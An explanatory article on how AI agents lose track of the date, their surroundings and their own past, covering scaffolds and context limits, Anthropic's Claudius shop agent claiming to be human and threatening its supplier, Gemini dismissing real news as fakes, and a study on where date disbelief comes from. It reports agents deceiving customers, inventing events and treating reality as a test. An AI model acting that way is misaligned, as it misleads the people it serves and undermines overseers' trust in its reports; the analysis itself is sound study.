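# How AI agents lose track of the date, their surroundings and their own past during long runs

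## What an agent has to know about its situation, and what counts as losing track of it

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, reading what they return and choosing its next step, until it finishes or someone stops it. One continuous stretch of this work is called a run, and it can last from minutes to months. On longer runs, agents sometimes make mistakes about their own situation, such as what day it is, how long they have been working, whether the company they are emailing exists, or whether they have already placed an order. Occasionally an agent is wrong about what it is. In 2025, Claudius, a shopkeeping agent run by Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), claimed to be human.

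Knowing what information the model has at each step makes such mistakes look less bizarre than they would in a person who had sat at the same desk all week.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, a few facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the response is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

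The scaffold has to send the whole prompt again because the model keeps nothing from one query to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so the developer resends the full conversation every time. The developer can also write earlier replies that Claude never produced. An agent's memory of sending an email five minutes ago is therefore text in the prompt, and if that text is wrong or missing, the model has no other record to check it against.

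A model's context window is the text it can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model learned from, and gives its size as up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Long runs still fill the window because tool output accumulates. As the text grows, the model's accuracy and recall fall, an effect engineers call context rot.

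The crudest way for a scaffold to handle the overflow is to drop the oldest text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a simulated vending-machine business over as many as 2,000 messages, and in most experiments the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Compaction keeps more by replacing the conversation so far with a summary written by the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that in Claude Code, a coding agent, the model then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The guide also warns that a summary can leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

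Agents also save notes outside the context window and read them back when needed. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of steps, and after each context reset it read its notes and continued what it had been doing. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives agents' statelessness as one reason developers began adding memory modules. Another is that agents drift from their overall goals, and a stored statement of the goal helps keep them to it.

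Whichever method the scaffold uses, the choice of what to keep comes before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* identifies irreversible choices of this kind as a cause of failures. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore stores a complete log of the run outside the context window, and the agent can fetch parts of it.

### Where its picture of the present comes from

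Anthropic tells its users that everything Claude knows about the world comes from either its training or the current context. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model because data from the last months before the end is often sparse. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs to January 2026, but its knowledge is reliable only to August 2025.

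A model depends on what someone puts in its context for anything that happened after its training data ends. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which describes some events of June 2026 and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice." Claude 4.6 needed a passage stating that Donald Trump was president. Willison explains that without this passage, the model would rely on its older knowledge and deny that Trump was president.

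A language model observes tokens, not elapsed time (Garikaparthi, 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*). It can know from training how long tasks take people, and it can read a timestamp if the prompt contains one, but it has no access to its own speed or to how long it has been writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds to generate on a data-center chip and twenty on a home computer, and the text would be identical.

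So the time has to come from the scaffold, and scaffolds differ in what they provide. The one in *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) regularly gives the model its elapsed and remaining time. The environment message that Bolin quotes from Codex includes the current folder and the type of command line, but no date. According to the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's chat apps supplied the date at the start of every conversation. Developers who build agents on the API do not get that prompt and have to add the date themselves.

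A date that was correct when the scaffold wrote it on the first day of a run is more than a week behind by the ninth day unless something updates it. Updating can also leave conflicting statements in the context. When the current folder changes in the middle of a Codex conversation, the scaffold adds a new message without removing the old one, and the model has to go by the later one.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, treat this as the central difficulty of long tasks. They take from the theory of decisions under partial information a formula for what an agent ideally has at each step:

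$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$, and $s_t$ is the actual state of the world, which the agent cannot observe directly. The belief state $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$, given that history. An ordinary agent has no written record of these probabilities. It has $h_t$, or a trimmed version of it, and must work out the current state from text that mixes old observations with its own earlier guesses.

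Luo and colleagues gave agents an explicit record of the current state and a routine that checked each update for contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. These agents outperformed every rival method on all four benchmarks, with a relative gain of up to 22.68% on a set of household tasks. Part of that gain came from a separate routine that pulls agents out of unproductive loops, but the result still fits the idea that an agent can have the evidence in its context window and fail to keep track of the present.

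### What it has to keep straight

An agent on a long run has to keep track of four things. It needs to know the date and how long it has been working. It needs to know which systems its tools reach, who it is dealing with, and whether any of its surroundings are simulated. It needs to know what it has already done. It also needs to know what it is, which in practice means knowing which tasks it can do, such as sending an invoice, and which it can't, such as carrying a box upstairs.

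Surroundings are hard for an agent to identify because everything reaches the model in the same form. In Anthropic's managed service, a tool call consists of a name and an input, and the result is a string of text, whether it came from a computer, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. In Vending-Bench, the agent emailed wholesalers, and GPT-4o wrote their replies. The scaffold can also misdescribe the setting, as when it described Claudius's messages as email although they went through the chat program Slack.

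An agent can know facts about itself without knowing that they apply to it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from philosophy in *Taken out of context*. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several things about Brad Pitt, but he does not know that he is Brad Pitt, and if he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, he will not go looking for it. He lacks self-locating knowledge. Likewise, a model may have read a great deal about how companies train and test language models and fail to apply any of it to itself. The date works similarly, because a model with a complete calendar for 2026 still needs to know which day is today.

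Doctors check something similar when they ask patients for their name, today's date and the name of the place they are in, questions listed in Merck Manuals' *Examination of Mental Status*. The comparison is limited because a language model never had an internal clock or a continuous memory, so it cannot lose them the way a confused patient has usually lost a sense of time and a continuous memory.

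### Disorientation defined

An agent is disoriented when it acts on a false belief about the time, its surroundings or its own past, even though it has access to evidence against that belief.

Here, an agent "believes" whatever its words and actions consistently presuppose. An agent that dates its report 2024, works out people's ages from 2024 and looks up the tax rules for 2024 believes that it is 2024. A single stray sentence doesn't establish a belief. If the agent recites the right date when asked but keeps working from the wrong one, it still believes the wrong one, because the definition concerns what guides action. This definition leaves open whether the agent experiences anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* similarly treats situational awareness, a model's skill at applying what it knows to itself and its circumstances, as something researchers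 can test for in behavior and should not confuse with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

Evidence is "available" if it is in the context window or the agent could get it with a tool it has. Whether an error counts as losing track therefore depends partly on the scaffold. Suppose compaction drops the record that an invoice was sent, and the agent sends the invoice again. The evidence was still available if the agent could search a full log of the run. If only the summary survived, the evidence was unavailable, and the fault lies with whatever wrote the summary.

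The definition deliberately leaves out whether the agent knows what it is. If a false claim to be human counted as disorientation, the idea that disorientation leads to such claims would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

Not every false belief counts, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two in its shortest Vending-Bench run. It acted as though its orders had arrived when they had not, and told its helper to stock the machine with them. This was disorientation, because the simulation sends an email when goods arrive and the agent had a tool for checking its storage. The agent also assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual rule was ten days in a row without paying the daily fee. This was an ordinary factual error about the rules of the task, like getting a capital city wrong, even though it did a good deal of harm in this run.

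### Four invented cases

Suppose an agent that books train tickets has no clock or search tool, and nobody has told it the date. It is December 2026, but the agent enters a day in 2025, close to its knowledge cutoff. It is acting on a false belief, but nothing it has access to contradicts that belief, so this counts as ignorance rather than losing track. One can fault the agent for guessing instead of asking, and fault its developer more. The same mistake would count as losing track if the agent had a command line where one short command would print the date, or if the booking site had already sent back a page with today's date at the top.

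Now suppose the system prompt gives the date as December 5, 2026. The agent rejects every available train, writing that the timetable is for a year that has not started yet, and the customer gets no ticket. This is the plainest form of disorientation, because the agent has the date in its context window but acts as if it were still an earlier year.

A different user asks for a bedtime story told by a lighthouse keeper in 1890. The agent writes that it is 1890 and that its knees ache from the stairs. Both statements are false, but this is role-play because the agent still acts on the real date outside the story. If the user breaks off to ask for a reminder, the agent sets it for 2026. If the agent instead enters 1890 in the user's calendar, or continues as the keeper after the user has plainly finished with the story, the request no longer explains its behavior. An agent that slips into a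 character nobody asked for is harder to classify, but the relevant evidence is still how it uses its tools.

Finally, a delivery agent looks up a parcel and finds that it will arrive on Thursday. It falsely tells an impatient customer that the parcel will come tomorrow, then sets itself a reminder to check on Thursday. The agent has deceived the customer, but it is not disoriented, because it uses the true delivery date in its own planning. The reminder is the main evidence for that judgment. Anthropic cautions users that invented answers easily feel like attempts to deceive, when the usual cause is missing or poor context. If there were no reminder, and no reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out its answer) that mentioned Thursday, an observer would have only the message to the customer and could not tell whether the agent had lied or misread the tracking page.

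## The Claudius episode of March and April 2025

Real cases are rarely as easy to separate as these. In the best-known one, Claudius, the agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, described conversations that never happened, told its customers it was human, and then found a way to drop the claim, all in about two days. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, is the main account. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, whose company Andon Labs ran the shop with Anthropic, have since given their own account, which differs in a few details that matter for explaining the episode.

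### What Claudius knew about the shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and charged the shop by the hour. Claudius could search the web, send email, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and keep notes, but it had no telephone.

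In Latent Space's *Reality* (2026), a podcast interview, Backlund said that they reused almost the exact code from Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts. Petersson remembered the first version taking about three days. A single running agent handled everything and switched between conversations, so what it wrote to one person could still be in its context when it answered the next.

Claudius was misinformed about parts of this arrangement. Its instructions described Slack messages as email, its actual email tool could not send real emails, and nobody told it that the wholesalers it wrote to were actually Andon Labs. The system prompt also gave Claudius a role that sounds like a person's, saying that it owned a vending machine and had a name, an email address and a "home office". But the same prompt stated plainly, "You are a digital agent", and explained that humans at Andon Labs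 could do physical tasks for it.

### The two days

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services."

In *Autonomous Organizations*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson and Backlund said that Backlund had been answering Claudius's formal business messages with the short replies people normally write on Slack. Claudius also complained that he was unprofessional and said it would replace Andon Labs. *What Is Claude?* (2026), a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, quotes part of the exchange. Claudius said it had phoned Andon's main office to complain, and Backlund replied that it had hallucinated the call and that Andon had no main office. Claudius then said it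 clearly remembered going to Andon's headquarters in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said it had gone there to sign their contract.

By the next morning, Claudius was promising customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Petersson remembers that it also gave a time, 11:30. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. According to Anthropic, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Petersson recalls that it got defensive and insisted it was a real person. It may well have done both, since it was in several conversations at once.

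Accounts differ on how April Fool's Day came up. Anthropic writes that Claudius eventually realized it was April Fool's Day. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that an uncomfortable employee first asked whether this was an April 1 joke, because people had begun to suspect Andon Labs of staging the episode. Claudius then recorded in its notes a long meeting with Anthropic's security staff, who supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, and neither company had planned a joke. Claudius told its customers that it had been modified as a joke, apologized, and stopped claiming to be human.

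Petersson says the whole episode lasted more than 36 hours. Even if it began at noon on March 31, 36 hours later would be the end of April 1, so either he was rounding up or Claudius recovered later than Anthropic's dates suggest.

| What Claudius said or did | Kind of error | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with Sarah | Own past; also surroundings, since there was no Sarah | An Andon employee's correction |
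| Threatened to change restocking service | No separate error; it acted on the quarrel | |
| Had phoned Andon's main office | Own past | It had no telephone, and Backlund denied that the office existed |
| Had signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace | Own past, implying a human identity | The system prompt |
| Would deliver in a blazer and tie | Identity | The system prompt and customers' objections |
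| Emailed Anthropic's security team | Surroundings: its tool could not send real email | Perhaps none |
| Had met with security staff | Own past | No trace of a meeting outside its own notes |
| Someone had modified it as a joke | Own past and surroundings | It could have asked Andon Labs, free of charge |
| Stopped claiming to be human | Identity error ends | |

None of these errors is about time. The only reported belief about the date was correct, and Claudius used it to support a false story about everything else. Most of the errors about its past and surroundings count as disorientation, because Claudius had contrary evidence or could have obtained it. Its belief that it was sending emails to security may not count, because an agent whose email tool appears to work has little reason to suspect that nothing is being sent.

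### Did a false memory turn into a human character?

Anthropic says it does not fully understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. The company published a few quotations from the episode but not the log, so any explanation has to rely on those quotations and on what the people involved remember.

The order of events suggests that Claudius came to claim it was human while defending a smaller claim, that it had talked with a Sarah. An agent could have done that, but Claudius had no equipment for a phone call and no body with which to visit a headquarters. In the exchange Lewis-Kraus quotes, the visit came up right after Backlund had denied the phone call. Petersson similarly says that Claudius began to think it was human in the conversation with Backlund, and that this then spread to its conversations with customers. That is easy to believe, since one agent was answering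 everybody.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) uses Claudius's promise to wear a blazer as an example of an AI assistant describing itself as human. In the longer version, Anthropic compares a language model to an actor or author who can produce a huge range of characters, including the assistant. If that is right, a context that contains someone's memories of signing a contract in person may lead the model to continue as that person.

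But a false memory of this kind did not always have that effect. On another occasion, Claudius mentioned a friend it had met a year earlier at an international snack conference, which would also have required a body. Employees asked it to invite the friend to speak at the office. As Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution, Claudius then played down the friendship, saying they had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. Backlund mentions no claim to be human afterward. The employees played along with the story about the friend, whereas Backlund flatly denied the phone call. That difference might have mattered, but two anecdotes can't establish that it did.

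The same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also claimed to be human without a long run or a false memory of a meeting. *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a Discord server where people and models from several companies share group chats. In May, Claude Sonnet 3.7 joined a conversation in which it had no earlier messages, announced that it had a secret, and said it was a person pretending to be Claude. It defended this claim for about a hundred messages. On another occasion it made a similar claim and kept it up for hundreds. The essay also reports that when the first conversation was restarted from the message about the secret, the model said more than once that the secret was that it was human.

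These cases suggest that Sonnet 3.7 slipped into a human character unusually easily. They don't show that it did so unprompted, since one participant in the first chat had been pressuring the models to use a vulgar nickname and later said that this probably made Sonnet 3.7 more stubborn. Another model, OpenAI's o3, told the same server that it was 99.97% sure it was human.

The essay's author suspects the cause was training that teaches a model to deny any humanlike experience. A model that then finds itself joking may conclude that it can't be an AI. The evidence for this is thin. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how connected it felt to the idea of a phantom body, Sonnet 3.7 mostly answered below 5, and often 0, while several other models usually answered between 6 and 8.

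A better test would use the Claudius log to restart the agent many times from just before it first claimed to have visited Andon's headquarters, keeping the earlier false memories in half the restarts and removing them from the rest. If Claudius claimed to be human about equally often either way, the false memories did not cause that claim.

### Was the setup to blame?

The misleading instructions do help explain the quarrel. Claudius believed it was exchanging business emails, and Backlund's replies were rude by that standard. According to Anthropic, Claudius had also discovered that parts of its setup were somewhat deceptive, including the use of Slack in place of email. Some suspicion of the people around it was therefore reasonable, although its specific complaints were mistaken.

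The prompt may also have made Claudius more likely to adopt a human character, since a shop owner with a home office is usually a person. Backlund said they chose the name Claudius to give the agent its own persona, and that with its long memory it felt like "sort of its own person".

The setup doesn't explain the timing so well. Claudius had been working under its instructions for weeks, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they changed on March 31. The instructions could have made an episode more likely, but they don't explain why it began that afternoon. The trigger could have been Claudius's discovery that its emails were really Slack messages, but Anthropic doesn't say when that happened. The explanation becomes much stronger if the log shows that Claudius noticed this shortly before it first mentioned Sarah, but the discovery did not start the episode if it came only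 on April 1, while people were arguing with Claudius about its body.

Researchers could test the broader version of the idea by rerunning the experiment with instructions that tell Claudius it is using Slack and that Andon Labs is acting as its wholesaler, changing nothing else.

### Was it the date?

Some commenters on LessWrong doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Claudius had been running the shop for about a month, and it claimed to be human only on April 1, stopping around the end of the day. They proposed that the model saw the date and took it as a cue to behave strangely. It could have done so without writing down a plan for a prank, so the absence of a plan from its reasoning trace would be little evidence against their explanation.

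The main difficulty with attributing the episode to April 1 is that it began on the afternoon of March 31, when Claudius invented Sarah and threatened to replace Andon Labs. The date could still have played a part if the scaffold stated it in UTC, the international time standard, because April 1 in UTC began at 5 p.m. on March 31 in San Francisco. That is late for something that happened in the afternoon, but not impossible. The part of the system prompt that Anthropic published contains no date, so nobody outside the project can tell what date, if any, Claudius was given.

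Claudius's behavior doesn't look much like a prank, either. It tried to alert a security team, and it used April Fool's Day as an excuse only near the end, after (if Petersson remembers correctly) a human had brought it up. The Discord cases are also evidence against April Fool's Day as the explanation, because the same model claimed to be human in May.

The date explains how the episode ended better than how it began. It gave Claudius a way to explain how it could have sincerely said it was human while being an AI all along. To test whether the date affected Claudius's behavior earlier, researchers could rerun the afternoon of March 31 with the clock set to mid-May.

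### Or bad luck in one long run?

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so an agent that runs for a month has many chances to write something odd. The agent then reads its own earlier messages and notes, so its later work can build on an odd statement. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

Backlund's experience with Vending-Bench supports the same explanation. He told Latent Space that the models of the time more or less crashed when their context windows were very full, and that their makers had not yet trained them much for long contexts. Perhaps March 31 was not special, and Sarah was one more invented detail that happened to come up during an argument.

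Chance could explain when the episode began, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Claudius claimed to be a person wearing a blazer, especially since the same model also produced a human character on Discord. Restarting Claudius a thousand times from noon on March 31 would show how much luck was involved. If nearly every restart led to a claim to be human, something already in the context was causing it. If only a few did, Anthropic happened to see a rare outcome.

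The explanation that fits best is that Claudius formed a false memory by chance, met a flat denial, and drifted into defending the memory with claims that could only be true of a human. The misleading setup probably made the argument worse. This is still a guess about one run, and the snack conference shows how easily a similar start could end differently.

### How it might have recovered

Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the behavior kept getting worse and then stopped abruptly. He suggested that the notes from the imaginary meeting may have been just the right text to cancel out what was already in the context. Claudius had resisted customers who told it that it was wrong about itself. The notes instead gave it a story in which its earlier claims were true and it was also an AI, and a next step, which was to apologize.

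If so, Claudius corrected its mistake about what it was by inventing another event. None of the accounts mentions it withdrawing the story of the meeting, so it may have gone back to work still believing that the meeting had happened.

A more mundane explanation is that the argument with Backlund may have dropped out of Claudius's context, if the shop's software removed the oldest messages as Vending-Bench did. Removing the meeting notes and replaying the last few hours would help decide between the two explanations.

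### Phase two, and whether it happened again

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a more competent shop. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius had new instructions, a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its prompt included an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Two more agents joined it, a manager called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius was also split into parallel branches that handled separate conversations and shared some memory.

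The December report mentions the earlier identity crisis and describes no new one. Several of the changes could have helped. A newer model may be less inclined to act as if it were human, a database lets an agent check a doubtful memory, and separate branches might have kept the quarrel with Backlund out of the customers' conversations. But Anthropic introduced the changes together or in overlapping stages, and says the phases were not completely separate. Nobody has reported testing Sonnet 3.7 in the new shop or Sonnet 4.5 in the old one. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both setups, but it gives no results that would separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

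It isn't certain that much of a problem was left to fix, because one episode in about a month is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. If such episodes arrive at random, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from more than five a month down to roughly one every three years. At the low end, we would expect a second phase without an episode even if nothing had improved.

Two of the newer agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, did send each other messages that were detached from the facts of the business, but neither claimed to be human in them. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been chatting all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had supposedly produced an infinite pipeline of business on four continents, although the shops were only in San Francisco, New York and London. Petersson suspects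 that after hours of this, the agents' contexts contained mostly each other's words. Anthropic eventually stopped it with more forceful prompting.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes. Petersson says that most of the AI labs now have a vending machine run by a version of Claudius. There appears to be no record of a second claim to be human from any of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because Backlund told Latent Space that the team skims the logs, occasionally has models read them, and probably misses things. Customers would quickly notice if an agent again promised to turn up in a blazer, but a false memory that stayed in its notes could easily go unread.

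## Getting the date wrong, and refusing to be corrected

As far as anyone has reported, Claudius had the date right while it was wrong about its past, its surroundings and itself. Other models are sensible about almost everything except the year, and some stick to the wrong year even after a user shows them the news.

### Why the guess comes out too early

A model with no date in its context still has some idea of the current year, because the text it learned from came from a particular time. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that idea in two ways. One relied on grammar. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and read off the probabilities of the next word. A model that expects "was" treats 1960 as past, and a model that expects "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The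 implied current year is the first year $y$ for which

$$p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})$$

The test covered 13 models that had only gone through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On average, the implied current year was about ten months from the model's knowledge cutoff. It was earlier than the cutoff year for eight models, the same for four and later for only one.

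The other method was to ask the models what year it was. Pretrained versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their training data ran to December 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from example responses to requests, the answer was 2023 every time. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the examples. The model answered 2223 when they added 200 to every year in the examples, and settled on 2021 when they removed every example that contained a year. So the year a finished model gives depends a good deal on the years in its fine-tuning examples.

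Both methods put the present near the end of the training data, and there are reasons to expect that estimate to be too early. Training data is sparse for the last months before a cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that fresh copies of the web also contain many old pages, which helps explain why models' knowledge often stops well away from the official date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, and noted that models may state a cutoff that is too early. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the model has a cutoff of March 2026, but its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025.

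The largest part of the error has nothing to do with the data, though. Nobody outside the company can use a model until the company releases it, and that can take more than a year. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of May 19, 2026. Counting from month to month, that is a gap of 16 months on the first day of public use, and it only grows from there. If people use the model evenly over its first year, the average gap is

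$$16 + \frac{12}{2} = 22 \text{ months}$$

(Counting from January 31 instead takes off about half a month.) A model that assumes the current date is its cutoff date is therefore wrong by at least 16 months every time a member of the public uses it. A model that guessed November 2026, 22 months after the cutoff, would be off by three months on average over that year and never by much more than six. It could make this better guess without a clock, using only some knowledge of how long companies usually take to release a model and how long people then use it.

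### Ignorance and disbelief

Date disbelief means refusing to accept the true date after someone has stated or shown it, as the ticket agent did when it rejected every train in 2026. The term doesn't cover a wrong guess made out of ignorance, when nothing in the context contradicts it.

Some complaints on Google's developer forum involve agents that don't know the date, and others involve agents that refuse to believe it, though it can be hard to tell which is which. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent that was converting a website to another format offered to add references, and every link it supplied was dead. It then explained that it took 2026 to be in the future. It may simply not have known the date and invented links to fill the gap. *Time craziness from the past*, from March 2025, is a clearer case of disbelief. Gemini 2.5 insisted that it was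 May 2024. The user sent it to a website that shows the time, and it replied that the site also gave May 2024. The user then sent a screenshot of a phone showing the right date, and Gemini called the screenshot hypothetical.

The best-known case came that November. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, recounts what happened from his posts on X. The model's pretraining data stopped in 2024. When Karpathy told it that the date was November 17, 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, and it answered that he had uploaded AI-generated fakes. It described the "dead giveaways" in the images. In a post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, Karpathy wrote that Gemini "kept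 inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

He eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines he had given it, found that they were true, and apologized for "gaslighting" him. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," but it has no internal clock, so the apology was slightly inaccurate about what had happened.

The most worrying detail is that the model claimed to see dead giveaways in pictures that, by Karpathy's account, were genuine. A model can ignore good evidence simply because it started out very sure of something else, but this one also reported flaws that supported its view.

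### How good evidence can fail

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this can happen without any failure to read the evidence. Write $R$ for "it really is 2026" and $E$ for what the model sees, such as a page of news with 2026 dates. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\text{not } R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)}$$

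Suppose the model starts out 1% sure that it is 2026, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that it is 1,000 times more likely to see such a news page if the year is 2026 than if it is not. Seeing one page then raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, so the model should be about 91% sure that it is 2026.

Now suppose the model thinks that if it is not 2026, someone has staged the whole scene, with invented articles and a false date. A staged scene would contain the same page, so the page is equally likely whether or not it is 2026. The last fraction is therefore 1, the odds that it is 2026 stay at 1 to 99, and the model's belief stays at 1%. A hundred more articles would make no difference, because the model would assume that whoever staged the first had staged the rest.

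Most cases should fall in between, with the model giving some weight to both an ordinary earlier year and a staged 2026. The table keeps the 1% starting belief and the factor of 1,000 and changes only how likely the model initially thought staging was. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such probabilities in Gemini.

| Belief in staging, before | Belief that it is 2026, after | Belief in staging, after |
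|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 0% |
| 1% | 48% | 48% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

In the third row, accurate news raises the model's probability of staging from 10% to 90%. The page rules out the ordinary earlier year, and most of the probability assigned to that year shifts to staging, which was the likelier of the two remaining explanations. This is how a wrong date can lead to the conclusion that the setting is fictional or a test, even in a model that isn't especially suspicious of people, as long as it rates a fake 2026 as likelier than a real one.

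It is reasonable for a language model to suspect that a 2026 date is fake. Researchers do give models false dates. In one experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues told models that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. Much fiction also opens with a future date. But the 1% is unreasonable, because anyone using a public model is using it after its cutoff, usually long after. A model with data up to January 2025 should therefore expect the year to be 2026 even before reading any news.

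### Treating the present as a hypothetical

The clearest record of this kind of reasoning is in blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). He asked Gemini 3.0 Pro ordinary questions on February 12, 2026, and copied out parts of its reasoning traces. When he asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini answered correctly, but its trace described the search results as suspicious because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. The trace included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

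When asked which language models were at the frontier, Gemini classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections and began analyzing how such projections affect people's expectations. When asked about the vice president hosting a radio show from the White House, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. The prompt gave the current time as February 12, 2026, which Gemini took as further support for its belief that this was a test. The date line was meant to prevent the confusion but made it worse, as in the third row of the table.

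When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, Gemini speculated that the system clock might be wrong, that the user might want predictions, or that it might be "a future model with future data". The last theory was close to the truth, because the date was later than Gemini supposed. Gemini decided that the user wanted a forecast written as news, and planned accordingly: "The key is to frame the date as the present."

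Kaufman says that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, and that the main problem is the time and text it uses on elaborate hypotheticals. If so, many of these episodes don't amount to disorientation, since the odd belief appears only in the trace and the answer is right for 2026. But the false date can affect what an agent does with the question about surprising events. If it believes it is writing a forecast, it may look up scheduled events and report them as if they had happened.

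One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* commented that Gemini's traces often look like this. Another recommended a post titled "Gemini 3 is evaluation paranoid and contaminated", where "contaminated" means that the model saw test material during training. Contamination would help explain the suspicion, because a model trained on many test questions could come to treat new questions as tests too. A third reader wondered whether the doubt is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page to take over an agent that reads it. A model trained to distrust surprising text from the web might also distrust surprising news. Nobody in the discussion proposed a way to test either idea.

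### Where the trait comes from

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has looked for the cause in the training data. It had already compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved similarly on safety-related tests, so later stages such as reinforcement learning probably didn't cause most of Gemini's odd habits. The team then examined the fine-tuning examples, which it calls rollouts and which a "teacher" model wrote for the new model to imitate.

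Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* starts from the observation that deleting examples of a bad habit from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data is a surprisingly poor way to stop a model from learning it. Date disbelief was one of three habits the team studied. They wrote 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document from 2026, and a grading model counted how often the response, or the reasoning before it, expressed doubt that it really was 2026.

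The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, a later version of the open model mentioned above, because OLMo 3 does not have the habit. They prepared several sets of responses to these prompts. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original OLMo set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

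Gemini 3 Flash doubted the date after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not after training on the OLMo data or on responses from Kimi or GLM. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same in every case, so the difference had to come from the responses. When the team mixed Gemini and OLMo responses at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.

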